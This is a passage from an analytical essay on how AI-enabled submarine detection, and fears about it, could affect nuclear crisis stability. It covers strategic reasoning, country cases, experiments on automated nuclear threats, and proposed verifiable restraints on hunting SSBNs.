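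The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing the software together with its operators while they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on both. To test for the three-report problem, examiners could also feed one false sonar contact into an exercise and count how many apparently separate reports of it reach the person playing the leader.

A government with SSBNs at sea could also have a second team assess the original data without using the first team's model or conclusions. This might take hours, which may be too long for a leader deciding whether to launch silo missiles before they are hit. A leader whose submarines can retaliate tomorrow can wait, unless someone has persuaded that leader that the submarines won't survive until then.

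## Strategic reasoning about feared vulnerability

In a crisis, a leader's decision to wait depends on how safe they believe the country's submarines are, and that belief can be wrong. Detection-range calculations suggest that quiet SSBNs in the open ocean are safe for now, but a government that doesn't trust those calculations might still act as if an enemy had found its boats.

In the survey by Medcalf and colleagues, Stephan Frühling defines crisis stability as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the enemy will. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that the more a nuclear-armed state trusts its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. Doubts about a second strike matter even if an attacker's sensors don't work. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought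 automation was more likely to "be seen to" help an attacker find nuclear forces than to actually help.

The argument runs like this:

1. A government comes to believe that a rival can find its submarines.
2. It sends boats to sea early, gives commanders more freedom to fire, plans to launch sooner, builds more weapons or sets up automatic retaliation.
3. The rival mistakes these precautions for preparations to attack and raises its own readiness.
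4. In a crisis, one side decides that war is coming anyway and that it had better strike first.

### Believing an exaggerated claim

A navy that learned to track enemy SSBNs would have good reason to hide it, because the enemy could respond with quieter machinery or different patrol routes. A state therefore can't take much comfort from the fact that no rival has claimed to be able to track its submarines. Frühling writes, for example, that American listening systems could follow particular tones from Soviet submarines across the North Atlantic and Pacific, and that the Soviet Union didn't realise how exposed its boats were until the 1970s.

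Boasts are little evidence either. Suppose analysts see a 5% chance that a rival has made a real breakthrough. Suppose also that a navy with a breakthrough would announce it 10% of the time, while a navy without one would boast anyway 30% of the time. After a boast, the chance of a real breakthrough is:

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 1.7%

The analysts should worry less after the boast and slightly more, at about 6.3%, after silence. These figures are invented, but they show why the Chinese simulation that gave a submarine a 5% chance of escape was a poor reason for alarm.

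Governments may still be alarmed. An adviser who dismisses a real breakthrough could leave the country without a deterrent, while one who takes a boast seriously will usually just waste some money. Erring towards alarm is sensible in peacetime but unwise in a crisis. Horowitz also expects people to overestimate many new technologies at first and later trust them too little, and considers the period of overconfidence the most dangerous for AI and nuclear weapons.

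The evidence on how detectable China's missile submarines are is also uncertain enough to support either fear or calm in Beijing. Stefanick reports that US naval intelligence in 2009 rated China's Type 094 as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. An older Chinese source put its noise about equal to that of the American Los Angeles class. Beijing could take more comfort from 2018 testimony to Congress, in which a retired US Navy intelligence officer said Chinese missile submarines weren't loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began.

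Exaggerated claims about submarine detection may be more dangerous when the country searching for submarines believes them than when the country hiding them does. The hiding country still has its submarines even if it wrongly thinks they have been found. The searching country might attack because it wrongly thinks it has found them all, and the ones it missed could then fire back. Horowitz warns that militaries too impressed by AI surveillance may take more chances in a crisis.

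### What a frightened government would do

Fear for its submarines does not, by itself, give a government much reason to strike first. Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to attack, S the harm if the enemy strikes first, and F the harm if the leader does. If war happens only when one of them starts it, striking first does less expected harm than waiting when:

p > F/S

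An enemy with secure submarines of its own can retaliate, so F is close to S. If F is 95% of S, the leader would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming before firing first. If the leader then learned that the country's own submarines were vulnerable, S would rise, because the enemy could strike without fear of retaliation. But nuclear war is already so terrible that S might rise by only 10%, which would lower the threshold to about 86%. The threshold would fall much further if the leader also expected a first strike to destroy most of the enemy's weapons. If that halved F, roughly an even chance of attack could be enough for the leader to fire.

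The danger is therefore greatest when both sides' forces seem exposed, as they might if the same AI sensors spread to every navy. If only one side's forces seem exposed, its fear should mostly lead to precautions. A terrified leader may not reason this way, but the argument that fear leads to war often leaves out what a first strike would gain.

Sending boats to sea early is the mildest precaution, and usually a sensible one, since a boat in port is an easy target. But an enemy watching several SSBNs leave port can't tell whether they are hiding or moving into range. Kristensen and Korda, also writing in the survey by Medcalf and colleagues, point out that a modern SSBN can hit a target in half the time a land-based intercontinental missile needs, and that all American submarine warheads are now accurate enough to threaten hardened targets.

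Giving captains launch authority in advance, known as pre-delegation, is more dangerous and less useful. Kristensen and Korda expect worry about communications to tempt governments to do it, and it does help a boat that has lost contact with its government. It doesn't help a boat being trailed by an attack submarine unless the captain may fire nuclear missiles when attacked. That would leave the decision to someone in much the same position as the captain of B-59 in 1962.

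Building more weapons takes years, so it affects an arms race more than a crisis. Kristensen and Korda think China has already developed more mobile missiles that launch faster because it fears for its ability to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that China is on course to have around 1,500 warheads by 2035. Ambition could explain much of this buildup as well as fear does. Whatever the motive, missiles that can launch quickly let a government fire before anyone has checked a warning.

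A government could also fear becoming vulnerable years from now. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes an extreme version involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. If states believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war before a rival gets it. Better sonar is a much weaker reason for such a war, because a state that expects its submarines to become detectable in 2040 has time to build an alternative.

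### Sinking the wrong submarine

A conventional war could endanger SSBNs even if nobody meant to threaten them. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state never intended the act, from inadvertent escalation, in which it intended the act but didn't know that this would cross the enemy's red line. If an American crew sank a Chinese SSBN after mistaking it for an attack submarine, the escalation would be inadvertent.

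Suppose 20 Chinese submarines are at sea in a bastion and 4 of them are SSBNs. If American crews can't tell the two kinds apart and sink five at random, they have about a 72% chance of sinking at least one SSBN. If they again find five but have a classifier that recognises an SSBN 90% of the time, and they let go the boats it identifies as SSBNs, the chance falls to about 10%.

Better hunting software could therefore make a conventional war safer. But China would see at most that a submarine had survived, and the same classifier would help a navy that wanted to sink SSBNs. Attacks on the sensors, escorts and transmitters that serve China's whole fleet could also alarm China without sinking an SSBN, because they would leave its SSBNs more exposed.

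American statements give Beijing some reason to doubt that such losses would be accidental. Stefanick recalls that the United States openly planned, in its 1986 Maritime Strategy, to attack Soviet SSBNs in their bastions throughout a war. In 2018 Harry Harris, then the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress that an armed Chinese SSBN would be a capability "that must be countered", though he might have meant by missile defence. In 2020 the naval analyst Bradford Dismukes wrote that the US Navy had made it known that it was considering attacks on Russian SSBNs in their bastions.

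Recent public US strategy doesn't emphasise hunting SSBNs, and the US Navy has fewer attack submarines to spare for it. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and those 50 would have many other tasks in a war over Taiwan. A cautious Chinese planner would still have to prepare for the possibility that some of them were hunting China's SSBNs.

### Who has most to fear

**The United States** has the least reason to panic because it has silos and bombers as well as quiet, widely scattered SSBNs. Horowitz suggests that confidence in these forces may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. But the SSBN fleet is shrinking. James Wirtz, in the survey by Medcalf and colleagues, counts 31 boats in one Cold War generation, 18 in the next and 12 in the one now planned. With only 12 boats, a rumour that one is exposed will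 matter more.

**Russia** has mobile missiles on land, so losing its submarines would not disarm it. Horowitz expects it to take more risks than the United States because it sees its conventional forces as weaker and might rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin described in 2018, may be a sign of this. It is weak evidence that Russia fears for its submarines, though, because Schwartz and Horowitz describe Russia's new underwater drones as a way around missile defences.

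China has more reason than Russia to fear for its submarines, because they are noisier and must pass through straits to reach the open ocean. Early dispersal would also be a bigger change for China, which has traditionally kept warheads apart from missiles. A Chinese leader who sent armed submarines out in a crisis would give up some central control when mistakes were most likely. Kristensen and Korda worry that growing threats to Chinese submarines could also erode the country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. New land-based missiles should reduce that pressure by making China less dependent on its submarines.

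Britain and France may have only one submarine at sea, so doubt about whether it would survive extends to nearly the whole deterrent. Suppose a British leader concluded that the patrolling submarine had an 80% chance of surviving instead of nearly 100%. If a second submarine had the same chance and the risks were independent, sending it out would raise the chance that at least one survived to 96%. It would add much less if the enemy had a classifier that could recognise every submarine of that class. The second submarine may also be under repair, and its departure would be visible. Britain could instead shorten its notice to fire, which is usually several days. An enemy couldn't see that change, but it would leave less time to correct a mistake.

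**India and Pakistan** depend much less on submarines. Kristensen and Korda estimated that in 2019 India had 12 naval nuclear weapons and Pakistan had none, although Pakistan was developing a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of 700 kilometres. Doubt about such small forces would do little immediate harm. It could do more as they grow, because short-range missiles force a submarine to patrol near the country it is meant to deter, where that country's anti-submarine forces operate. James Goldrick, a retired Australian admiral, expects India to give submarine hunting a high priority, perhaps with quiet American and Japanese help. If Pakistan came to believe that this help had made its submarines visible, distance and time would give its leaders little protection. Horowitz names Pakistan and North Korea as states that might find automation more tempting than the United States does.

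Frühling warns against general rules and prefers to judge each pair of rivals by its own geography and strategy. That seems right, since India might feel secure against Pakistan but exposed to China with the same submarines.

### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for retaliation, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that, once someone had switched it on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it checked for a working link to the Soviet leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

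Perimeter was a response to the fear that an enemy would kill the leaders before they could give an order. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports a similar reaction in crisis games run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, in which players who feared a total breakdown of command often wanted to automate launch completely. The games were short and stressful, and players rarely had to explain how their system would work.

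Automating launch is a poor response to fears of vulnerability, particularly for submarines. Software can't treat a submarine's silence as a sign that it has sunk, and an automatic launch order would still have to reach the submarine underwater and pass the crew's checks.

A state might instead want automation to frighten others, much as a driver in a game of chicken can force the other to swerve by throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat works better when a computer will carry it out. Their experiments used a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO's attack, and intelligence agencies had confirmed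 that the system was on.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
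| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, and 10.9% strongly opposed defying the ordinary one. The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which may have weakened the contrast between the two threats. The MPs read both versions in random order.

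The MPs became less willing to fight even though, on average, they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. This result is the hardest to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz, who call the effects "meaningful but modest", suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they couldn't bargain with the decision-maker, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

None of the three experiments involved submarines or asked anyone to automate their own country's weapons. They measure how the target of a threat reacts, which helps explain why a government might be tempted to automate but can't show that a frightened government would do so. Participants were also told that the system was real, which removed a large practical obstacle, since a government could lie about having one and a rival would struggle to find out. Horowitz adds that leaders usually dislike tying their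 own hands in a crisis and that militaries want weapons that work, which are both reasons not to give launch decisions to a computer.

### Doubt on the attacker's side

Uncertainty about detection also protects submarines. Suppose both governments believe there is an even chance that an attacker's new system works. If it works, it gives a 90% chance of destroying every boat, and if it doesn't, the attack will fail. An attack would then have a 45% chance of destroying the whole force and a 55% chance of leading to nuclear retaliation. That risk of retaliation should deter almost any attacker, although the chance of losing every boat could still frighten almost any defender.

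Both sides see the same odds. The outcome depends on whether the defender understands that the attacker is frightened too. A defender who understands this can wait, but waiting is harder for one who thinks the enemy is reckless or has been misled by its own engineers. Stefanick makes the related point that a state has to convince its adversary, as well as itself, that its SSBNs will survive. This is difficult when nearly all the evidence for their survivability is secret.

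States can also adapt. Stefanick lists decoys, jamming and hull coatings that absorb sonar pulses, and describes equipment that could sense an incoming pulse and partly cancel it with sound. Russia is replacing its older SSBNs with Borei-class boats that may be nearly as quiet as American ones. Escorts can help too, and Frühling agrees with Stefanick that better detection may favour the defenders in a bastion.

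This is a good answer to slow-moving fears. A government that hears a worrying claim in 2027 can investigate it, change its patrols and put money into new boats. It is a weaker answer to a claim that arrives during a crisis, when only existing decoys and escorts can help. Escorts also have drawbacks. A frigate guarding an SSBN can't do anything else, and a rush of warships towards the bastion might look like mobilisation.

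### The little that governments have shown

The Soviet case is the best historical test. Soviet submarines were exposed for years without Moscow knowing, so the exposure caused no panic. After Moscow found out, and once its missiles could reach the United States from the Arctic, it pulled its SSBNs back into defended bastions. This supports the claim that belief drives behaviour more than actual exposure does, and counts against the idea that fear leads quickly to looser control or early launch. But the Soviet fear was accurate, and Moscow had time to respond. There seems to be no public case of a government raising its nuclear alert because of a false claim about submarine detection.

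Without such cases, theory can show how a false belief might lead to war and which conditions would make that more likely, but not how often it would happen. Horowitz admits it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

The argument is also hard to prove wrong because it can fit whatever a state does. Automating can be read as fear, buying escorts as adaptation, and doing nothing as confidence. Researchers would need evidence of a government's confidence from before it acted, such as internal papers or interviews. Comparing countries is not enough, because if Russia and North Korea adopted riskier automation than the United States, fear for their second strike could explain it, but so could the distrust that autocratic leaders often feel towards their own soldiers, as Horowitz points out.

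### Limits on hunting SSBNs

Kristensen and Korda suggest several restraints on submarines and those who hunt them, and Schwartz and Horowitz propose a ban on automated launch. They differ greatly in how easily a rival could check them:

| Restraint | What a rival could check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Don't harass, trail or hunt SSBNs | Very little, because a good follower stays hidden | Proving compliance would reveal where attack submarines are |
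| Don't send many SSBNs to sea at once | Satellites can count boats in port | It forbids a frightened state's most sensible precaution |
| Announce when an SSBN leaves base | Satellites can often see the departure | It tells a hunter when to start following |
| Limit the launch tubes on each boat | Satellites can photograph the tubes | It limits the missiles but not the hunters |
| Don't automate nuclear launch | Very little, because states won't share the software | A state could cheat, or pretend to |

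A ban on trailing SSBNs would address the fear most directly, but it is the hardest measure to verify. An SSBN's captain may never hear a trailing vessel, or may hear something and be unable to prove what it was. The limit on missile tubes is much easier to check. Kristensen and Korda imagine a maximum of ten, or even four, which would leave enough missiles for retaliation but fewer for a first strike. This might reassure the country those missiles threaten, but it would not make the submarines harder to find.

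Schwartz and Horowitz accept that nobody could reliably verify a ban on automated launch, but argue that a binding agreement would still give states more to lose by cheating. Horowitz also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Militaries would use it to share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. If an underwater drone collided with an SSBN, the two navies would at least have a way to discuss whether the drone had been following the submarine.

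The United States could also limit its own submarine hunting without a treaty. David Logan, whom Stefanick quotes, suggests that reducing the nuclear risk may mean limiting operations against Chinese SSBNs and giving up some of America's conventional advantage. That loss could be large, because Chinese attack submarines would shelter in the same waters. China could not confirm that American submarines had stayed out, but it could watch for patrol aircraft and surface ships with its own radar, so it would find a limit on those easier to believe.
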